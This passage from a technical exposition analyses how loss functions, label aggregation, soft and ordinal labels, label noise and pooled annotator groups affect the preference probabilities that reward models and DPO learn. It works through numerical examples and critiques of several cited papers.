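| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | none |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | −ln σ(m − 1) | 1.431 | 0.81 | 0.96 | σ(1 + d)/(σ(1 + d) + σ(1 − d)) |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q) | 0.663 | 0.66 | 0.82 | (σ(d) − 0.1)/0.8 |
| Focal, exponent 2 | −(1 − q)² ln q | 0.317 | 0.58 | 0.69 | the general formula |

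The squared loss is four times the Brier score. With q = (1 + d)/2, the loss on a vote for A is (1 − d)² = 4(1 − q)². The optimal difference is 2p − 1, which is only 1 even when the votes are unanimous, so a single vote no longer drives the scores towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a squared loss for this reason, in a method known as IPO. One drawback is that the loss rises again once the margin exceeds its target. The optimal margin never exceeds the target, but a model that shares parameters across many pairs may overshoot on an easy pair and be penalized for ranking it too confidently.

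With the exponential loss, the score difference only has to be doubled, which temperature scaling with T = 1/2 does exactly. But this loss penalizes mistakes much more heavily than the logistic loss. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 5 points has a loss of 148 instead of 5.01, so a few mislabelled pairs can dominate training.

The hinge loss elicits only the majority's choice. Between d = −1 and d = 1, the expected loss is linear, 1 + (1 − 2p)d, so for any p above one half the minimum is at d = 1, whether p is 51% or 99%. Applying the logistic function to d = 1 gives 0.73, which is close to the true probability at p = 0.7 only by coincidence. No later correction can recover p from the optimal scores, because they depend only on whether p is above or below one half.

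Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 0.9 and a label of 0 with 0.1. The model then outputs 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), from which p is easy to recover. Some software instead spreads the 0.1 over both outcomes, which makes the labels 0.95 and 0.05 and the output 0.68 when p is 0.7, so a developer has to know which convention was used. Smoothing also limits the damage from single votes, because the best prediction for a unanimous pair is 0.9 rather than 1. People often use smoothing when they suspect labelling mistakes. Switching to another convex proper loss would not solve that problem, since Reid and Williamson show that none of them is robust to misclassification noise.

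### Focal losses

A focal loss concentrates training on difficult examples by multiplying the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the recorded winner. This makes the model underconfident. When 90% of people prefer A, the standard version with exponent 2 has its optimum at 0.69. Once the model favours A, the factor shrinks the loss on votes for A much more than the loss on votes for B, so the minority affects the optimum more than its share warrants. The optimal probability q still rises steadily with p, the share of people who prefer A, so the distortion can be undone. With g(q) = −(1 − q)² ln q, the formula p = g′(1 − q)/(g′(q) + g′(1 − q)) recovers the share, converting 0.58 back to 0.70, for example.

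*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of language models from China, uses a variant for its reward model. With q again the predicted probability of the recorded winner, the loss is

−(1 − 2 · max(0, q − ½))^γ · ln q,

with γ = 2. The discount applies only when the model already ranks the pair correctly. For a wrongly ranked pair, the factor is 1 and the loss is the ordinary log loss.

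This changes which report minimizes the expected loss. When annotators split evenly, a report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, while a report of 0.61 or 0.39 has an expected loss of 0.621. Moving from 0.5 to 0.61 shrinks the factor on half of the votes from 1 to about 0.61, and the loss on those votes falls by more than the loss on the other half rises.

| True p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
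| Optimal report, standard focal loss | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Optimal report, InternLM2's loss | 0.61 or 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The optimal report is never between 0.39 and 0.61, but it otherwise rises with p, so p can in principle be recovered from it. In practice, a network would have to make its score difference jump as p crosses one half, and near a tie the loss favors reporting a preference that the annotators don't have. Checking only p = 0.7 would not reveal these problems, because the optimal report there is almost exactly 0.7.

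### Margins

A developer who wants the model to separate the winner from the loser by some minimum distance can subtract a constant from the margin inside the logistic function. With the loss −ln σ(m − 1), the margin on every vote must be one point larger to reach the same loss. This applies to votes for both A and B, but the majority has more votes, so the implied probability moves away from one half. At p = 0.7, the optimal margin grows from 0.847 to 1.431.

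Temperature scaling can't fully correct this because the right divisor for d changes with p. It is 1.69 at p = 0.7 but 1.41 at p = 0.9. The exact link in the table works if the margin is the same for every pair.

In practice, the margin often varies between pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 introduced the margin loss in 2023 with a margin that depends on how much better the annotators found the winner. Suppose the margin is 3 when annotators call the winner "much better" and 1 when they call it "slightly better". With 70% of votes for A, the reading is 0.81 if every vote has a margin of 1 and 0.96 if every vote has a margin of 3. Nobody has rated the strength of preference for a new pair, so the developer doesn't know which link to invert. A reading of 0.81 is consistent with p = 0.70 if the margin was 1 and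 with p = 0.55 if it was 3.

### Weighting votes by strength

The alternative is to put the strength outside the logarithm. Wang and her co-workers' scaled Bradley-Terry loss is −w · ln σ(m), where w is 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A vote with weight 3 has the same effect as three identical votes, which makes the optimum easy to find. If w_A is the average weight among people who prefer A, and w_B the average among people who prefer B, the model reports

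p · w_A / (p · w_A + (1 − p) · w_B).

Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. The model's probability for A is 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.44, so it ranks B first although most people would choose A. The probability would also be 0.44 if 44% of people preferred A and everyone felt equally strongly. The model's probability therefore doesn't determine p, the share of people who prefer A, and the objective is not honest. If both groups feel equally strongly on average, the weights cancel and the probability is correct.

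Sometimes 0.44 is the more useful number. If A has slightly nicer wording and B avoids an error that seriously bothers the people who notice it, a developer may well want the policy to learn B. This number is A's share of the total strength of preference. But it depends on treating "much better" as three times as strong as "slightly better" for every annotator. With a weight of 2 for the strong preferences, the same votes give 0.54 and A comes first. A developer who wants both quantities can train one output on unweighted votes and another on votes weighted by strength.

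The margin loss uses the same annotations but handles these votes differently. With a margin of 1 on the votes for A and 3 on the votes for B, the loss is minimised when the model gives A a probability of 0.79. If all the margins were 1, that probability would be 0.81, so tripling the strength of the minority's preference lowers it by only 0.02. The effect is small because the derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, and a vote that already contradicts the model is close to that limit with or without a margin.

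Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on the same data. Three to five annotators judged each pair and had to choose one response unless both were invalid. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They dropped pairs with widely scattered judgments or an average that rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model twice with each loss, starting once from the ordinary chat model and once from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners.

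| Starting point | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness model (93.0% before this step) | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best both times, but its lead was about one point, and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to use by its RewardBench score, which favours lucky runs. When they used the three losses to train policies directly, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with 95% intervals of about three points either way.

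Their explanation for why the margin loss did worse is also open to doubt. If annotators call the winner much better and the model puts it ahead by only 1 point, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. They suggest that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct ranking. But the derivative is −0.88, so the update raises the winner's score further. Any harm would have to come from that update's effect on other pairs.

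RewardBench measures only which response gets the higher score, so none of these figures shows how accurate the probabilities are. The labels would distort the probabilities anyway, because each label is a rounded average of similar judgments rather than a random vote.

Unlike the pairwise models, the helpfulness model learns from ratings of single responses. It was trained to minimize squared error against ratings from 0 to 4, so it estimates a response's expected rating. The difference between two expected ratings doesn't determine how people would vote. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

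### Margins that the model computes

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates a margin from the reward model itself, so it doesn't need strength annotations. Its reward models judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character. Each model can still generate text, so it can assign a log-probability to any response. The margin M is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's. The loss is −ln σ(m − M), plus a small term that preserves the model's ability to generate text.

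This margin behaves quite differently from a constant one, because it changes sign when the winner and loser trade places. Let a be the log-probability of A minus that of B. A vote for A costs −ln σ(d − a) and a vote for B costs −ln σ(a − d), so the optimum is

p = σ(d − a).

The margin shifts every score difference by a, but doesn't exaggerate the majority's lead. A developer who still has the log-probabilities can subtract the shift. Without the subtraction, even the ranking can be wrong. If p = 0.7 but the model assigns A's text a log-probability 2 units lower than B's, the optimal score difference is −1.15, so comparing the scores would favour B. Fang et al. later choose extra training pairs by adding M to the score gap, although the log-odds at the optimum equal the gap minus M.

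The reward models nonetheless ranked responses much better with this margin. They agreed with human labels 68.6% of the time on whether responses fitted the character's background and 66.4% on how appealing they were, compared with 56.5% and 55.1% for the Bradley-Terry loss. Removing the term that preserves text generation lowered the first two figures to 65.0% and 61.5%, so that term accounts for part of the gain. The advantage was smaller on general-purpose comparisons, at 90.5% against 87.4% on RewardBench. The initial role-play models had fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs each, which probably left them far from the population optimum. The optimum determines how to interpret a well-trained model's scores, but it does little to predict which loss learns fastest from a small dataset.

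### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

All of these losses also work in DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons by applying the loss to a score derived from the policy's probabilities.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. For a given reward r, the best policy has the form

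π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Computing Z would require summing over every possible response, but Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. The remaining term, β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the *implicit reward*. It splits into one term per token because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. DPO puts the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss.

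The population optimum is therefore the same as for a Bradley-Terry reward model, and at p = 0.7 the implicit rewards differ by 0.847. But with β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 8.47, so the odds of generating A rather than B are about 4,800 times what they were under the reference policy. If the two responses were equally likely before training, the policy will now almost never produce B, even though the implicit rewards correctly imply that 30% of people prefer it.

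Any other loss on the margin can replace the Bradley-Terry loss, and the general formula then gives the link for the implicit rewards. IPO, for instance, applies the squared loss to the difference between the two log-ratios.

### Savage's curves and the choice of loss

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces DPO's seemingly separate ingredients to a single proper loss. It builds on Savage's description of proper scoring rules as convex curves.

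For the log loss, the curve is G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and its slope at q is ln(q/(1 − q)), the optimal Bradley-Terry score difference. For the Brier score, the slope is 2q − 1, the optimal difference under the squared loss. A *canonical* link uses the slope of the curve as the score, so the loss and the link come from the same function. The Kullback-Leibler penalty in RLHF also comes from the log loss, since it measures the extra expected log loss from reporting the wrong distribution.

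Zhou and colleagues then replace each component in turn. They argue that the penalty should come from a proper loss, because the policy learned in one round ought to be the best starting point for the next. With more than two possible responses, the log loss is essentially the only proper loss in which the loss for each response depends on that response's probability alone. Changing the penalty while keeping that convenient form therefore usually makes it improper. To keep the penalty proper, they propose summing a two-outcome proper loss over all the responses.

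Their main theorem concerns the loss on the margin. For any strictly increasing function ψ and any strictly increasing link, there is a strictly proper loss for which ψ, combined with that link, gives the penalty for one of the two outcomes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the loss and the model of human choice independently, and that the loss need not be convex.

The theorem guarantees less about honesty than this suggests, because it fixes the loss for only one outcome. Take ψ = σ with the logistic link, so that reporting q gives a loss of q when B wins. If the loss when A wins is q − ln q, the resulting score is strictly proper, since the expected loss is q − p ln q, which has its minimum at q = p. But preference training applies the same function to whichever response won, so the loss when A wins is 1 − q instead. The expected loss is then p + (1 − 2p)q, which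 is the linear score again, and the best report at p = 0.7 is 1. The developer can't choose the link freely when both outcomes share one function, because that function determines it.

The same distinction matters for margins, which Zhou and colleagues accommodate by allowing annotators to abstain. With a margin of 1, their model says that people choose A with probability σ(d − 1), choose B with probability σ(−d − 1), and otherwise decline to choose. For two equally good responses, 27% would pick each and 46% would abstain. This is a coherent account of human choice, but training on forced votes doesn't recover it, because the loss never scores an abstention. If 70% of the votes go to A, the loss is lowest at d = 1.431, where the abstention model predicts that A gets 88% of the votes from people who choose. If annotators could decline, and the loss included the negative log-probability of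 declining, it would be the ordinary log loss over three outcomes. It would then give honest probabilities wherever the abstention model can fit all three.

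## How the labels change what is learned

When a reward model trains on labels of 0 and 1 with a strictly proper loss, it minimizes its expected loss on a pair by outputting the probability that the label is 1. That probability equals the preference probability p only if each label is the vote of one randomly drawn annotator. In practice, developers merge votes, ask for ratings on a scale or pool groups with different tastes, and annotators make mistakes.

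### Majority votes

Suppose five annotators compare each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict. If p = 0.7, at least three of the five choose A with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The optimal Bradley-Terry score difference is then 1.64 instead of 0.847, which gives a predicted probability of 0.84. This is the probability that a new panel of five would choose A, and it overstates the probability that one person would. Larger panels increase the distortion.

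| True p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Majority of 11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Majority of 101 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For an odd panel of known size, the optimal report still rises steadily with p, so a developer could in principle convert 0.84 back to 0.70. The conversion stops working with a large panel. At p = 0.7, raising p by one percentage point raises the optimal report by 1.3 points for a panel of five, but by about a thousandth of a point for a panel of 101, which any error in the model's report would hide. The conversion also fails if the developer dropped pairs with close votes.

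Majority labels can also make preferences harder for scores to fit. If scores imply that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, they also imply that A beats C 84.5% of the time. Taking the majority of five labels for each pair changes the log-odds to 1.64, 1.64 and 3.50. No set of scores can match all three, because the log-odds of A beating C would have to equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.28.

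The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects keep only the majority's verdict and treat the vote shares as noise. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds, in a simplified model of labelling, that keeping the individual labels can make it easier to train a well-calibrated model. Methods that use every label also learn faster than methods that use merged labels, provided that their assumptions about how people label are correct. Methods that use merged labels depend less on those assumptions.

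### The Brier score does not rescue merged labels

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of distortion to the loss. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which is about lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain, they write that the Bradley-Terry loss turns preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same hard label. They recommend strictly proper scoring rules, particularly the Brier score, because these preserve annotators' confidence.

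The claim is easy to check by working out the optimal reports for two such pairs under three kinds of label.

| Label on each record | Bradley-Terry loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's vote | 0.51 and 0.99 | 0.51 and 0.99 |
| The population's majority choice | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The share of the population preferring A | 0.51 and 0.99 | 0.51 and 0.99 |

The two columns are identical. The Bradley-Terry loss is strictly proper, and it accepts a soft label s by giving a weight of s to a vote for A and 1 − s to a vote for B. So the vote share is lost when someone reduces the votes to a single label while building the dataset, and replacing the loss afterwards can't recover it. The claim more accurately describes common software, which expects a chosen and a rejected response and has no field for a vote share.

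The Brier score may still help during training. When the recorded winner already has a reported probability of 0.99, the derivative with respect to the score difference is −0.01 for the log loss and −0.0002 for the Brier score. The Brier score therefore pushes much less hard towards certainty on a single vote, although it too is minimised for that vote at a probability of 1.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest getting soft labels from an AI system by asking it for a confidence score. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to output the AI system's average stated confidence. That average is a preference probability only if the system's confidence matches the share of people who prefer A.

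### What soft labels do add

If a soft label S averages to p, the expected loss is still lowest when the reported probability q equals p. Log loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the label's average. For the Brier score, the expected loss is again (q − p)² plus a constant, here the variance of S, which doesn't depend on q.

Averaging several votes into a soft label reduces noise. At p = 0.7, a single vote has a variance of 0.21, and the share from five votes has a variance of 0.042. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is σ(d) − S, so its variance also falls by a factor of five. Soft labels also push the scores towards infinity less often. A single vote always does so, but five votes do so only when they are unanimous, which happens 17% of the time. A four-to-one split has a finite optimal score difference of ln 4 = 1.39. Entering the five votes as separate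 records has exactly the same effect as entering their average once with a weight of five.

These comparisons hold the number of pairs fixed. Five votes on one pair cost about as much as one vote on each of five pairs, and a network that generalizes well may learn more from the extra pairs.

Some losses use soft labels but don't train the model to reproduce them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats the labels as estimates of p but changes DPO's loss to −ln σ((2s − 1)d). For s = 0.7 this is −ln σ(0.4d), which keeps falling as d grows, so the optimum is an infinite d, just as it is for s = 0.99. The soft label affects only the speed of training. The change is meant to improve the policy's outputs. In a simulated problem with 100 possible actions, the ordinary soft-label loss reproduced the data accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely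 action had a low reward. The modified loss moved probability towards high-reward actions.

### Ratings on a scale

Annotators often say how much better a response is, and a developer who turns "slightly better" into a number is also creating a soft label. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) state that this is harmless if the numerical labels for each pair average to p, a condition they call marginal unbiasedness. For instance, if p = 0.8 and the allowed labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the condition holds when 60% of labels are 1 and 40% are 0.5.

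The condition is hard to meet because people must use the scale in a particular way. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer A, 30% slightly prefer B, and the developer codes these answers as 0.75 and 0.25. The average label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, so the model learns 0.60 even though 70% of annotators prefer A. Liu and colleagues would instead tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population prefers the response. Each annotator must then forecast other people's votes, and the method works only if the forecasts are right on average. Liu and colleagues appeal to the wisdom of crowds, citing a 1907 report on 787 guesses of an ox's weight whose average was off by one pound. People may be less reliable at estimating how many others share their taste.

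Under the condition, the population loss is the same for every label scale. Liu and colleagues prove that finer scales reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models can fit random noise, and so tighten the bound on overfitting. To test this, they took the true probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and generated unbiased labels from them on four scales. They trained two small models on each set of labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

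| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

The differences almost vanished on held-out pairs from the training source. The Llama model's log loss against the true probabilities was 0.574 when trained on two-level labels and 0.571 when trained on exact probabilities. This fits the theory, since the labels differ only in noise and the training set was large. But the experiment was designed to meet the condition, so it doesn't show whether human ratings meet it.

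A second experiment varied the share of ties in 32,768 training pairs. Without ties, the Gemma model ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly but had a log loss of 6.48, so it was extremely confident in its rare errors or far too certain where the true probabilities were moderate. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose slightly to 94.7%. A label of 0.5 penalizes any large score difference, so ties probably kept the scores from growing. With only ties, the loss was 0.693, or ln 2, as expected from a model that outputs a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

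### Learning what the levels mean

Developers can let the model learn the numbers for the levels instead of choosing them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with the ordered logit model, a standard tool for survey answers, which places thresholds along the line of score differences. The probability that an annotator picks a level below a threshold ζ is σ(ζ − d), and training fits the thresholds together with the scores. With only three levels (A, tie and B) and thresholds at 1 and −1, this is the abstention model from the previous section.

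The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded level. It is strictly proper for the whole distribution of ratings, so its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution, provided the model can express it. The probability that an annotator prefers A is the sum of the probabilities of the levels that favor A. With innermost thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 and a score difference of 1, the model predicts that 62% of annotators prefer A, 18% prefer B and 20% see a tie. Among annotators with a preference, 77% prefer A. Applying the logistic function directly to the score difference would give 73%.

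The model computes the probability of every rating level from a single number, d. If 70% of raters slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, the ratings have two separate peaks, and the model can't reproduce them with thresholds that also suit ordinary pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with seven-level human ratings. They compared their method with the margin loss, the scaled loss and fixed soft labels. The version of their method with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons across two accuracy benchmarks, so its advantage in ranking is modest, but it was much better at predicting the ratings. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the human rating 72.5% of the time. The best of the other models reached 48.7%, even with thresholds fitted to its scores after training.

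They also claim better calibration, because the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to 0.50 with the ordered logit training. These gaps are not directly comparable, because the ordered logit training penalizes large thresholds, which can shrink the scale of all the scores. A fair test would compare the probabilities from each model's own link function. Still, the Bradley-Terry model was clearly overconfident in places, with gaps of nearly 20 on some errors, equivalent to odds of hundreds of millions to one. It had trained for eight passes over the data, long enough for the overfitting described earlier.

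Learned thresholds work well even when annotators use the scale differently. When the researchers shifted every label by one level, the thresholds moved to compensate, and average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% on clean labels.

### Flipped labels

An annotator who misclicks or loses concentration may record the opposite of their preference. If this happens with probability ε regardless of the preference, A wins a recorded comparison with probability

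(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

This is the same distortion as label smoothing, so with ε = 0.1 a preference probability of 0.7 becomes 0.66. The majority's choice still gets the higher probability as long as ε is below one half.

A developer who knows ε can also undo it in the same way, by subtracting ε from the reported probability and dividing by 1 − 2ε. The division magnifies errors in the report, by a factor of 1.25 at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information. The alternative is to put the flips inside the loss, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their loss on a recorded vote for A is

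−ln((1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)).

The model predicts the flawed label, while σ(d) can converge to the true probability of 0.7. With the correct flip rates, this loss provably has the same optimum as ordinary training on clean labels.

Smoothing labels that already contain flips distorts the probability further. With smoothing of 0.1, a recorded share of 0.66 becomes 0.628. Robust DPO corrects the average by, in effect, replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 1.125 and −0.125 when ε = 0.1, which returns the expected label to 0.7. But the loss on a single record then has no lower limit as the score difference grows, so a flexible model can overfit even more easily.

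Xu and colleagues let the flip probability ε vary between pairs and estimate it with logistic regression on features such as response length. In one test, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of AI-rated responses and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. However, the flips also came from a logistic model of such features, so they followed a pattern that the method could learn.

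Real flip rates are harder to estimate. A recorded share of 0.66 could come from p = 0.66 without flips, p = 0.7 with 10% flips or p = 0.82 with 25% flips, and all three give the same loss. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as repeat labels from the same annotators, or assumptions about which pairs annotators tend to mislabel.

### Groups that disagree

If votes from different groups are pooled, a random vote still elicits the population's p, which averages over the groups. But these averages may not fit any single set of scores, even if each group's preferences fit a set of their own.

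Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size. The first gives responses A, B and C scores of 3, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 3, 3 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model is exactly right within each group. In the pooled population, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that matched the first two figures would imply 88% for the third.

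*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's group. It proves that Bradley-Terry training on uniformly chosen pairs then ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. Borda count is the rule behind the reversal discussed earlier, in which the fitted model followed total wins.

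For a small example, let 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | True probability | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the model ranks B first even though most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. If the developer had never sampled C, the model would have ranked A first and given it a 60% probability of being preferred to B. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-copies of a response can also change the ranking, because each copy counts as another opponent.

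Majority labels give a different winner. Halpern and colleagues point out in the survey that these labels turn Borda's rule into Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. A comes first because it wins both of its contests. Merging votes can therefore change which response the policy learns to produce, as well as the reported probabilities.

Borda's rule also rewards strategic voting. If the 60% claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. A strictly proper loss trains the model to predict the votes accurately, but it doesn't encourage annotators to vote sincerely.

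Even a perfectly honest p doesn't measure how much people benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out. The omission saves most users a little time but greatly harms a minority. They prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

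One method gives each response a mean score μ and a variance v, and reports Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(v_A + v_B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides people can then have a high variance, which keeps its probabilities closer to one half. In a test on a dataset where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, differences between the mean scores explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the conflict without being given each annotator's instructions.

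*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise votes are not enough to recover hidden types of annotator, and that this takes rankings of three or more responses. For instance, suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. Full rankings would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population puts B first, while a third of the second does.

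### Reward functions that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares four authors with the survey, proposes replacing the single score with several trained reward functions, each with a weight. The reported probability for A is the total weight of the functions that score A higher than the other response. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this probability and p is at most ε. This standard is stricter than calibration as defined earlier because it compares the two probabilities pair by pair.

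Such a set can represent some preferences that scores cannot. For example, three equally weighted functions, one for each group's ranking, reproduce the two-thirds cycle described earlier. But no such set can reproduce a cycle of 70% majorities, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the average size of the majorities can't exceed two-thirds.

Halpern and colleagues show that 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough, provided that some reward function can represent each annotator. They prove this by drawing k annotators at random and using their reward functions. The share of these functions that vote for A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k functions must do as well as this average. The guarantee is loose for small sets. With eight functions, the typical error is at most 18 percentage points, and guaranteeing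 at most 10 points takes 25 functions.

The proof doesn't show how to find the set, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and known values of p. However, if the class of reward functions isn't too flexible, a set with a low error on enough sampled pairs will also have a low error on new pairs.

Another theorem limits the total weight of functions that disagree with people unusually often, and shows that removing them reduces accuracy only slightly. The theorem is not very informative when people often disagree with each other. In one of the paper's datasets, the majority averages 63% of votes, so every function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. With a multiplier of 3, no function can meet the theorem's definition of an "outlier", because it would have to disagree more than 100% of the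 time.

In practice, the researchers build the set one function at a time:

1. They train the first reward model on observed vote shares with a squared-error loss.
2. They subtract the current set's reported probability from the observed share of each pair.
3. They train the next model to fit these remaining errors, using the logistic function as a smooth substitute for a vote.
4. They add the model, refit all the weights and repeat.

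Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and a model outputs 1 to vote for A or 0 to vote for B. If the first model votes for A, the remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The second model gets closest to this by outputting 0. Weighting the two votes by 0.7 and 0.3 then matches the observed share exactly. The same weights apply to other pairs, so later models have to correct the remaining errors.

They built sets of eight reward functions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets, which averaged 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. Three datasets used human annotators, and the fourth used scores from other models. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single function that casts one deterministic vote per pair, and the gains levelled off at about six functions. The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another. They differed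 least on the smallest dataset, which covers only summaries.

That comparison is a weak test of honest probabilities. A deterministic voter outputs 0 or 1, so at p = 0.7 its squared error is at least 0.09, while a model that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.04. The constant 0.5 has a lower error than the best deterministic vote on every pair whose majority is below 75%. A more natural comparison is with a single Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares, which could in principle output exactly 0.7 through the logistic function. The comparison with deterministic voters doesn't show whether the set would be more accurate than that model. The set's clearer advantage is that each member represents a consistent point of view, which a developer can use to train a separate policy.

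## Generative reward models trained by next-token prediction

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, then writes text ending in a verdict such as "A" or "B". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models that turn the probability of a label token into a score from models that write a critique. Next-token prediction is an honest objective if the model outputs the label directly. If it writes a critique first, its preference probability is an average over every critique it could write, and the probability it gives after any one critique can be far from that average.

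### The verdict token

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, fine-tune a language model on records that hold a prompt, two responses and the letter of the winner. The loss is

−ln π(winner's letter | prompt, A, B),

which is the cross-entropy loss that trains language models on any other text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that this is the log score, applied to one token at a time. For a pair with p = 0.7, the optimum gives "A" a probability of 0.7, "B" a probability of 0.3 and the rest of the vocabulary nothing.

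In practice, a judge model may put some probability on tokens other than the verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies correctness judgments, adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict, then divides each sum by the total for all verdicts. If "A" has 0.63 and "B" has 0.27, the normalized probability of "A" is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. This division is harmless because the loss is the negative logarithm of the total verdict probability plus the ordinary log loss on the normalized probability.

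The normalized probability equals σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the network's raw outputs for the two letters. This has the same form as Bradley-Terry, except that each raw output depends on both responses. The judge is therefore a case of the joint model f(A, B) described earlier, so it can also represent cycles and is also sensitive to the order of the responses.

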